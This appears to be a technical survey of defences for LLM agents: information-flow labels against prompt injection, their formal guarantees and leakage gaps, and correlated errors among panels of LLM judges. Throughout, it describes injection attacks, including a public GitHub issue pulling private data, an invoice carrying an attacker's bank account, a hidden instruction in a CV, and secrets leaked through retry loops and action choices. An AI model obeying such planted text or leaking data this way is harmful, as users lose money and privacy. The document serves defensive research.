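| Plain, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Adding labels to the plain agent removed a third of the approvals without changing how many tasks it completed overall. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, is built on FIDES but also has access to the labels and policies. Before opening an untrusted variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the actions it plans to take next. It can then look for a way to finish the task without opening the variable.

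Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, so that the system treats it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. By endorsing the email first, the user gives one approval instead of ten.

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, Prudentia needed no approvals and no injection diverted it. But the only user tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post, which never require the agent to read untrusted text before choosing an action.

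These counts assume that users approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. In 2023, Willison expected users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible instead. Fewer requests may help users pay attention to those that remain. However, labels replace approval only as a defence against attackers. If a model misunderstands a trusted request and deletes the wrong file, the action still passes the check.

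### What labels cost in 2026

Strict labels still prevent much legitimate work. In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and code checks each step against the labels. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, turning on the label checks reduced AgentDojo task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs ended because a plan failed the check, usually because it would have passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input.

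Planning before reading any tool results had already reduced successful attacks to 0.4%, and the checks reduced them to zero. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by labelling individual fields, or by requiring trust only for the arguments that need it. For example, a payment might require a trusted recipient but not a trusted description.

The drawbacks grow as labels spread. Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it produces is labeled sensitive, as is everything other agents produce from that output. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this "label creep" in a simulation without language models. Five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls each, and an agent's label could only become stricter. The paper measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or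 came after the agent had received some.

This share depended on how the agents were connected. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, a star with an orchestrator in the middle raised it by about 5 percentage points over an ideal arrangement, and a ring raised it by about 3. A fully connected network matched the ideal, because no agent had to pass on data meant for another. The star arrangement gives each specialist a fresh context, but the orchestrator handles the results and accumulates their labels, which it can then spread to agents that didn't need the data.

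Dividing the work among more agents also limited how far the labels spread, but in a fully connected network the number of connections to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too. None of these changes eliminated the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels. Their measure is only a rough guide to lost work, since a policy may allow many of the affected calls.

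*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. An output that barely depends on a secret would then not need the secret's full restrictions. More precise tracking can be slow, though. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that methods based on variables or repeated model runs add enough delay to limit their use in agents that must respond quickly.

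### Labels that outlast a session

An agent with a long-term memory can store an attack one day and act on it later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has put their own bank account on the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent saved the account number without its label, nothing marks the number as untrusted.

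SPA stores each result as a value, its label and a short description. When the model plans a later task, it receives only the description, which an earlier planning call wrote before any tool had run. It can then include a step that retrieves the value with its original label. On Tuesday, a policy that requires a trusted account number would reject the payment. It would also reject a genuine invoice from the same source, which illustrates why the checks stop so many tasks.

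To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. With the label checks on, the agent retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. The checks reduced completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%, and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the attacks were mostly designed to work immediately, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that are stored in memory and take effect later.

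When an agent summarizes untrusted text, the summary can lose the label that marked the text as untrusted. For example, an agent might read a hostile web page and save a summary of it as its own note. A digital signature would confirm that the agent wrote the note, but not that the content came from the web page. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore stores each note with a signature and links to the earlier entries it came from.

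Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 that estimates how strongly the earlier entry influenced the new one. The new entry takes the least trusted label among the earlier entries whose link weights exceed a threshold. Software can set every weight to 1, so that each entry the model had read counts fully, or have another language model estimate the weights.

A label tracked with estimated weights can disappear over several summaries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight is 0.90 at the first summary and shrinks by 30% at each later one, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no strong links counts as trusted by default, so the threshold has to be low enough to keep the label through the longest chain of summaries the builder expects.

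Before a sensitive action, the system checks the labels of the memories it is based on. The system can allow the action, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted memories and have the agent try again. It can also replace a single argument. For example, if the agent takes a payment's recipient from an untrusted note but the correct one is in a trusted bill, the system uses the one from the bill.

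In scripted tests without a real language model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack that Ouyang and Hou tried, while signatures alone stopped one. They also ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo with a real model that they had deliberately made vulnerable. Adding the links reduced the number of successful attacks from six to zero.

### Labels on branches and subagents

An agent can keep its context trusted by sending a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted material. In APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, this copy is called a child branch. It starts with the parent's conversation and label. If it started with an unrestricted label instead, it could send out secrets that the parent had already read.

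As the child reads, its label becomes stricter while the parent's stays the same. If the parent discards the child, nothing the child read affects the parent's context or label. If the child returns ordinary text, the parent takes on the text's label when it accepts the result. The parent can also fix the form of the result in advance. For example, a support agent might send a child to read a public issue and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name from a fixed list.

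Even when the child must answer in a fixed form, a hostile issue could lead it to report the wrong severity. The builder has to decide whether the parent may treat such an answer as trusted. Discarding the child also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

APPA checks the label that a call would produce, not just the current one. For example, a tool might read a confidential ledger and email it in a single step. The context is still unrestricted before the call, so checking only the current label would let the email go out. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call if the recipient isn't allowed to read the ledger. After each call, it checks what the tool returned before the result enters the context.

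When APPA refuses a call, it lists ways to proceed, such as completing a required earlier step, getting approval for that exact call, or using a child branch. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows, APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks with three 2026 models, and no attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the list of ways to proceed. On another benchmark, AgentThreatBench, APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks and again stopped every attack.

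Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against them. Kravchenko and colleagues caution that these results reflect the policies they gave FIDES, which left out some of Bench-Corp's requirements, such as sending a document only to an exact recipient. So the comparison doesn't show that FIDES's method is weaker.

A programming language can also make subagents inherit restrictions. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject forbidden operations before a program runs. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only records from the database DBLP. The function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only values of a special type, and only the function that fetches records from DBLP can create those values.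 If the model invents a record, the type checker rejects the program.

The model's program can call another agent, which keeps its tools but must satisfy the same types. The parent can make those types stricter but not looser. Zhou and colleagues used an existing Haskell library to enforce confidentiality labels in the same way, and report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

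### Labels in products

Some of these mechanisms are available to developers, mostly as optional or experimental features. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, can label its results if a developer turns this on. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted.

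These labels address an attack that researchers had demonstrated on coding assistants. A stranger posts an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one. If a developer's agent reads the issue and obeys, it copies private material into a public comment. Once the agent has read from both repositories, its context is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy blocks public comments from such a context. The policy doesn't affect agents that work only with public repositories or only with private ones.

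Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a security module that hides untrusted results in variables and can query a quarantined model. The developer chooses whether actions that fail the check are blocked or sent to a person for review.

Labels are useful only if tools supply them, and most don't yet. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that lack them, but someone has to write the labelling code and choose a policy for each tool. Microsoft also suggests cautious defaults, such as treating results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has experimental support for labels, but it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

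## What the guarantees of labelled systems cover, and how they are relaxed

FIDES and CaMeL check the labels on data before an agent sends it anywhere. But an agent can also give information away by what it chooses to do. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential memo about a takeover and then opens the target company's website only if the deal is going ahead. The request contains nothing from the memo, but the site's owner can see the visit.

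Copying the memo into an email would be an explicit flow, because the email would contain the data itself. The visit is an implicit flow, because the data determines which action the agent takes, or whether it acts.

Untrusted data can flow in both ways too. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe a web page that asks a research agent to include a patient's details in its memo, but in different words. This is an explicit flow even though no sentence survives unchanged. In another case, an agent normally passes search results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned result says that everything must first go to an outside address, so the agent calls a different tool and sends its material there. The poisoned text determines the choice of tool, which is an implicit flow. (The agent also copies the address from that text, so the example isn't purely implicit.)

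Their auditing tool, NeuroTaint, looks for such flows in an agent's logs after a run. It replaces the suspicious text with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. Cai and colleagues report that a baseline modelled on FIDES missed the redirected call, but that baseline looks for known paths between tools. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, labels each tool call with the context in which the model chose it. The trusted-action policy would therefore block the call as untrusted if the model had read the poisoned result. The implicit flows that FIDES leaves open are mainly leaks of confidential data.

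### Explicit secrecy

The confidentiality guarantee that Costa and colleagues state for their labelled agent loop is called explicit secrecy. It fixes the steps that the agent took in one run and asks what the same steps would have done with different confidential data. Write g for the combined effect of the steps on the stored data, and d1 and d2 for two possible versions of that data at the start. Then

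```
if d1 and d2 contain the same public data,
then g(d1) and g(d2) contain the same public data
```

In the takeover example, g is "read the memo, then open the website". These two steps leave the same public trace whatever the memo contains, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. A run that read the memo and then posted its text online would not satisfy it.

The definition holds the steps fixed, so it does not cover what can be inferred from the steps themselves. For example, an observer who sees the tool calls may learn something about the data that influenced them. The definition also leaves out timing and the size of network messages, and it assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

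Noninterference would also cover the choice of steps. Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read confidential data. For example, an assistant that had checked a private calendar could no longer search the web. Web browsers and the phone-monitoring system TaintDroid also compromise by enforcing less than noninterference.

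Costa and colleagues describe the remaining leak as limited, and a single website visit does reveal at most about one bit. Garby and colleagues object that leaks through control flow can become efficient when data and instructions are interchangeable, as they are for a language model. An attacker who can steer the agent might make it encode a secret in a long series of harmless-looking choices. A builder can write a policy that blocks some of these choices, for instance by refusing web visits from a confidential context, but explicit secrecy doesn't require such a policy.

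### A theorem for every program in a language

To get the stronger property, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, the small programming language with the `fork` and `clear` commands. FIDES and CaMeL build the split between a privileged and a quarantined model into their architecture. In LLMbda, a programmer can write the split in a few lines. In outline:

```
quarantine(question):
    fork:                      # work on a temporary copy
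        clear                  # empty the copy
        return ask(question)   # only the reply comes back
```

Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent in it. If the program asks a question containing an untrusted email in a copy of the conversation, the copy becomes untrusted. The main conversation keeps its old label when the program discards the copy, but the reply is still untrusted. If the reply contains code, the interpreter runs it under the copy's label, so its results are untrusted too.

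Garby and colleagues proved that every LLMbda program satisfies "termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference". As in the earlier probabilistic definition, noninterference compares the probabilities of outputs. It means that someone who can see data only up to a certain label learns nothing about data above that label, including from the choice of steps. "Termination-insensitive" means that protected data may still affect whether the program finishes. This exception matters in practice because a program that fails a label check doesn't finish.

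Suppose a program has these probabilities under two possible secrets:

| | Prints "yes" | Prints "no" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Secret 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The definition allows this pair if the unfinished runs could have ended in a way that made the two rows identical. This is possible exactly when the larger number in the first column plus the larger number in the second is at most 1. Here the sum is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1, so the pair passes. If the program always finished, the two rows would have to be equal. The leak is also limited, because half the total difference between the printed outputs (0.15 here) can't exceed the average probability of not finishing (also 0.15).

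The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proofs are about the interpreter that calls the model, and the theorem covers programs that the model writes during a run. The theorem holds even if the model doesn't resist attacks, provided that each reply depends only on the conversation and the program contains all the data sources with correct labels. If a developer labels a stranger's email as trusted, the theorem offers no protection against that email.

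### Where tracking stops

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in its tracking. One is that CaMeL labels only the assignments a program makes, so it misses information revealed when an assignment doesn't run. Suppose a public variable starts as "rich", and a program changes it to "not rich" only if a secret account balance is low. When the balance is low, the assignment runs and CaMeL labels the variable secret. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

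The same problem arises in LLMbda's conversations. Its interpreter stops any program that would add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Whether the run stops can still reveal a bit of information about the secret, which the theorem permits.

The other gap is in the code around the tracker. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. The loop can run many times and carries no labels from one attempt to the next, so these bits can add up. Fourteen are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. An LLMbda program inside an untracked loop would leak in the same way, because the theorem only limits the leak per run.

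Garby and colleagues therefore put the retry loop inside LLMbda when they built their own agent, Randori. A failed attempt that had read untrusted data would then make every later attempt untrusted. Randori avoids this by first running the model's attempts on made-up data, where reading a file returns placeholder text. Once a program works, the model writes a final version for the real accounts. Zhou and colleagues follow the same principle in their Haskell system, whose guarantee requires the surrounding code, the retry logic and the model's programs to all be in the typed language.

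### Testing the guarantee on bank accounts

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking environment, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They ran every combination three times with each of three models, and the attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
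| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, no endorsement | not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | not tested | 37.5% |

Randori matches CaMeL's completion rate when CaMeL runs without policy checks, and turning those checks on roughly halves CaMeL's rate. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about 20 points or more in either direction, so the true rates of Randori and CaMeL without checks could differ considerably. Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks comes from looser rules, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse untrusted data.

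In 97 of the 144 combinations behind the security figure, the attack needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain. Writing the program before reading any untrusted data defeats those attacks without labels. Only the other 47 combinations, or 423 runs, test the labels, and both successful attacks were among them.

Models might also resist an attack without help from the labels. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out on AgentDojo's Slack tasks by making every injection succeed at the model level. Whenever a subagent read data containing an attack, they deleted the subagent's real task and left only the data. With the label policies on, all 735 attacks still failed for each of four models. Without the policies, up to 42% succeeded. The policies also reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 494–558 to 294–351, depending on the model.

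### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is a deliberate exception that lets protected data out. Once the builder of the scoring system declassifies the revision so that B can read it, the labels no longer limit what B can learn from it about A's opinion. An auditor can at least find the exception in the program and ask whether it is justified.

Endorsement, which lets untrusted data count as trusted, accounts for part of Randori's completion rate. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in an untrusted file, the program has to endorse the account number and the amount, because the payment tool accepts only trusted arguments. In the table, removing endorsement lowers the completion rate by 12.5 points with Qwen and 10.4 with MiMo.

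Both successful attacks relied on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Without endorsement, the labels would have blocked both the fraudulent payment and a genuine one.

Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets. An attacker who writes a false bill may divert a payment, but no untrusted text, endorsed or not, can turn confidential data into public output.

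Endorsements also work only in code that runs under a trusted label. If untrusted text leads the model to write code that contains an endorsement, that code runs under an untrusted label, so the result stays untrusted. An attacker could get around this if an earlier endorsement had already made the text trusted. An optional safeguard therefore marks every endorsed value and stops the program if it tries to endorse one again. The researchers haven't yet worked out precisely what this safeguard guarantees.

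In Randori, a model writes the endorsements before the program reads any real data, so a hostile file can't cause it to add one. But nothing prevents the model from endorsing everything by mistake, and the theorem doesn't cover that error.

### Letting a few bits through

Another relaxation, in FIDES, lets an agent act on a yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email. FIDES can also allow a choice from a fixed list. A choice among three tasks, for example, carries at most 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3), so an attacker can't fit an instruction into it.

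One bit can still do harm if an important decision depends on it. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, a fraudster only needs the quarantined model to answer yes. One-bit answers also add up, so a policy that allows one bit per question has to limit the number of questions.

A limit on how many bits can pass is especially weak protection for an independent evaluation, because B shouldn't know whether A accepted the report, and conveying that takes only one bit.

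Garby and colleagues also object that nobody can tell on a given run whether an admitted value is the harmless exception the builder intended or a real leak. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the test doesn't show how the feature performs.

LLMbda can similarly restrict endorsement to a list of permitted values, such as categories of email, that the programmer writes in advance. Only values on the list become trusted. This works for categories but not for account numbers, so paying a bill still requires an unrestricted endorsement. The list has to be fixed because computing it during the run would remove the limit. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a bound on the number of bits that pass.

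### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

Other relaxations address over-labelling, in which an output takes on the labels of text that the model ignored. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in open-source programs that call a language model. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. The strict rule is therefore right about most inputs in a single call, but the unnecessary labels accumulate over many steps.

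One remedy is to regenerate a response from only the messages that influenced it. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *RTBAS* that an earlier method of this kind needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of labels. Their system instead uses a screener to pick the relevant parts of the history before each step. The screener is either a language model or a small neural network that reads attention scores from an open model.

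Code then combines the labels of the chosen parts and masks everything with a stricter label, and the agent's model works from what is left. If the screener overlooks a confidential email, the agent usually can't read that email either, so the mistake leads to a worse answer rather than a leak. The masking makes this safer than trusting the screener and deleting labels.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, but this holds only for copied content. The screener reads the whole history, so confidential or hostile text can influence which parts it selects. The label on the next step doesn't record this implicit flow.

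In its developers' tests with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. The developers also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, on which the language-model screener asked for an unnecessary confirmation in 8% of cases, compared with 30% when the agent always asked. In 11% of cases, it hid private data and carried on when it should have asked the user.

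### Measuring influence in bits

A different approach is to measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, make small changes to the numbers that represent a piece of text inside the model, and calculate how far the probabilities of the next token move. They treat the model near that prompt as a noisy channel. If the output responds with strength s1, s2 and so on in different directions, and the changes have variance τ, the channel carries

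```
½ log2(1 + τ s1²) + ½ log2(1 + τ s2²) + ...   bits
```

In their example, a hiring assistant must reject candidates with less than five years' experience. An applicant with two years' experience has hidden an instruction in the CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant obeys. The measure assigns 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the hiring rules and 16 to the rest. A policy could flag the recommendation because most of the influence comes from untrusted text.

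Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their measure doesn't understate the information flow, but only for small changes around one particular prompt. The proof doesn't cover how the output would respond to a larger change, such as replacing a prior score of 2.1 with 4.6. Someone also has to choose how many bits are too many. In some of their tests, text that the measure flags as suspicious goes to a language model, which makes the final decision about whether the flow is acceptable.

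Xu and colleagues prove that a model may have used an input even if small changes to that input barely affect the probability of its output. The effect shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the word the model chose. Suppose B's rubric requires it to reject any report without sources, and B writes "reject" with probability 0.999. The rubric decided the outcome, but a small change to it would hardly move the probability. For one in five outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, all other words together had less than 1% of the probability.

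Deleting an input and rerunning the model can also make an input that the model used look unused. If A's score appears both in a message and in the file's metadata, deleting only one copy may not change the output.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, instead measures how much attention the model gave each input, and learns from labelled examples which inputs the model actually used. An input that gets very little attention can still determine the output, so the tool can limit its error rate but can't guarantee that it is right about any single input. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels. Since only 12% to 14% of inputs were unnecessary, this is roughly 5% to 9% of all labels. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

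The chance of a miss also grows over a long task. At a miss rate of 1% per call, an untrusted label that had to survive 20 calls in a row would disappear about 18% of the time if the misses were independent. The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can write text that resembles none of them, and the miss rate for that text could be much higher.

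## What separate calls still share, and what separation costs

Suppose code separates two judges, A and B, so that B's request is byte-for-byte the same whatever A said. Both judges accept a report whose sources don't exist. Neither influenced the other, but their agreement may be little evidence that the report is sound, because a weakness that misleads A can mislead B in the same way.

### Three reviewers who count for less than three

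The outputs of separate calls are independent given the report and the model's weights. Across many reports, the same outputs can be strongly correlated.

Suppose three separate calls to one model review a batch of bad reports. One in five of these reports has fabricated sources that look real, and each call wrongly accepts such a report 80% of the time. Each call wrongly accepts the other bad reports only 5% of the time. On any one report, the three calls err independently. Across the whole batch,

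```
one call wrongly accepts       = 0.2 × 0.80  + 0.8 × 0.05  = 0.20
all three wrongly accept       = 0.2 × 0.80³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.10
all three, if errors were
independent across reports     = 0.20³                     = 0.008
```

All three calls accept the same bad report about 13 times as often as they would if each made errors independently at the 20% rate. If half of all incoming reports are bad, and each call independently accepts good ones 90% of the time, then a report that one call accepted has an 18% chance of being bad. If all three calls accepted it, the chance is still 12%, compared with 1% if their errors on bad reports were independent.

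A standard formula converts the correlation ρ between the errors of n reviewers into an effective number of reviewers, meaning the number of independent ones whose average error would vary equally little:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

The errors in this example have a correlation of 0.56, so the three reviewers count for about 1.4.

Separate calls to the same model can share most of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. For a given question and prompt, the errors of two answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, the correlation was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of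 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%.

More randomness in the sampling changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but did not change the error the agents shared.

Repeating a call to a judge model mainly tests the judge's consistency. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each from identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. A second identical call will therefore nearly always return the same verdict as the first, whether or not that verdict is right.

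### Shared instructions, documents and training data

Judges built on different models can still share a rubric. If the rubric doesn't include checking that the sources exist, the judges might all fail to check. Fortuna and Bertalanič found an effect of shared instructions by accident, because some of their teams had an older version of the prompt and others had a revised one. Before they adjusted for this, teammates' errors on the same question had a correlation of up to 0.65 in one model.

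Shared documents can also make one piece of evidence look like several. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that all read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge reviewed their reports with access to the original material. The paper suggests recording which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself, so that later agents can recognise repeated interpretations of one source.

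Models from different companies also learn from overlapping training data. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, in which all agents share the same internal representation of an item. Unless that representation determines the right answer, adding agents cannot eliminate all error, and no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. The builder has to check some items by other means, such as having a person read a random sample of those the agents did not select.

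### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They picked the same one 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

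Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two most accurate models available may therefore make shared errors more likely.

Voting can't fix errors that most of the voters make. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

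In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. A third of the pairs were those people disagreed about most, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings.

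*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar correlation among 21 judge configurations that checked product data, though that panel did beat each of its members. New prompts for the same model family added little, because errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

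| Source | Answers combined | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | 9 from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Because the tasks differ, the rows can't be used to rank the panels, and a correlation measured on one task may not hold on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. With so few tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36, but even 0.36 is well below 0.77.

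Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often all the judges on a panel are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time. The first two err independently, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If the third is instead wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are never wrong together.

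Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Still, a builder who estimates the risk of a panel of models from pairwise figures could underestimate it by half.

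### Choosing a second judge

Builders often pick a second judge from a different company in the hope that it will fail differently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two judges with error rates p1 and p2 both accept a false claim:

```
P(both accept) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))
```

If both judges wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate judge from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2%. But if the replacement wrongly accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5% even with the lower correlation, which is almost as high as before.

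Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal state. With one kind, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate judge may therefore be a better choice than a more different one.

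They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester gives both judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for shared errors.

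### Pooling answers without assuming too much

Some systems combine the agents' probabilities instead of counting votes. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, multiply the probabilities that the agents give each answer, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the exact probabilities if the agents' private information is independent given the correct answer and all answers were equally likely beforehand.

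Suppose five agents each give "accept" a 70% chance and "reject" 30%. The pooled probability of "accept" is

```
0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.986
```

If all five rely on the same information, the right figure is still 70%. Zhang and colleagues say their independence assumption is "unlikely to hold in practical LLM deployments" because training data and tools overlap. They say the pooled answers will then be overconfident. Even so, their method chose the right answer more often than voting or debate on all six benchmarks they tried. Overconfidence does the most harm when a program acts on the probability itself, for example by skipping human review when it is above 95%.

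Li and colleagues make a narrower claim for DarkForest, the system that collects every answer before any agent sees another's. They aim only to avoid adding dependence between agents while the system runs, which routing can achieve. They don't assume that the agents are statistically independent.

DarkForest also discounts agents that tend to err together, using examples with known answers. The discount depends on how much more reliable a pair's agreement is than its better member alone. If the better agent is right 80% of the time and the two are right 85% of the time when they agree, then

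```
discount factor = (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25
```

If they were right 95% of the time when they agreed, the factor would be 0.75. Estimating the factor requires labelled examples that resemble the real work, and the estimate could be wrong for unusual cases.

### Channels in the servers

Separate calls may also run on the same machines. Providers often cache the processed opening of a prompt, so a later request with the same opening costs less and usually finishes sooner. Response times can therefore reveal something about earlier requests. Gu, Li and colleagues found caches shared between users at seven providers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025).

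Providers limit this by confining each cache to one customer. Google Cloud, for example, restricts caches for Claude models to a single cloud project, according to its *prompt caching* documentation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three providers and found no sharing between accounts when customers connected directly. When a gateway sent many customers' requests under its own credentials, the providers treated them all as one customer, so those customers shared a cache. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

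Servers also process several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order of some calculations and therefore the rounding, so the same request may get slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is handling. Server software can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations, but this usually slows processing.

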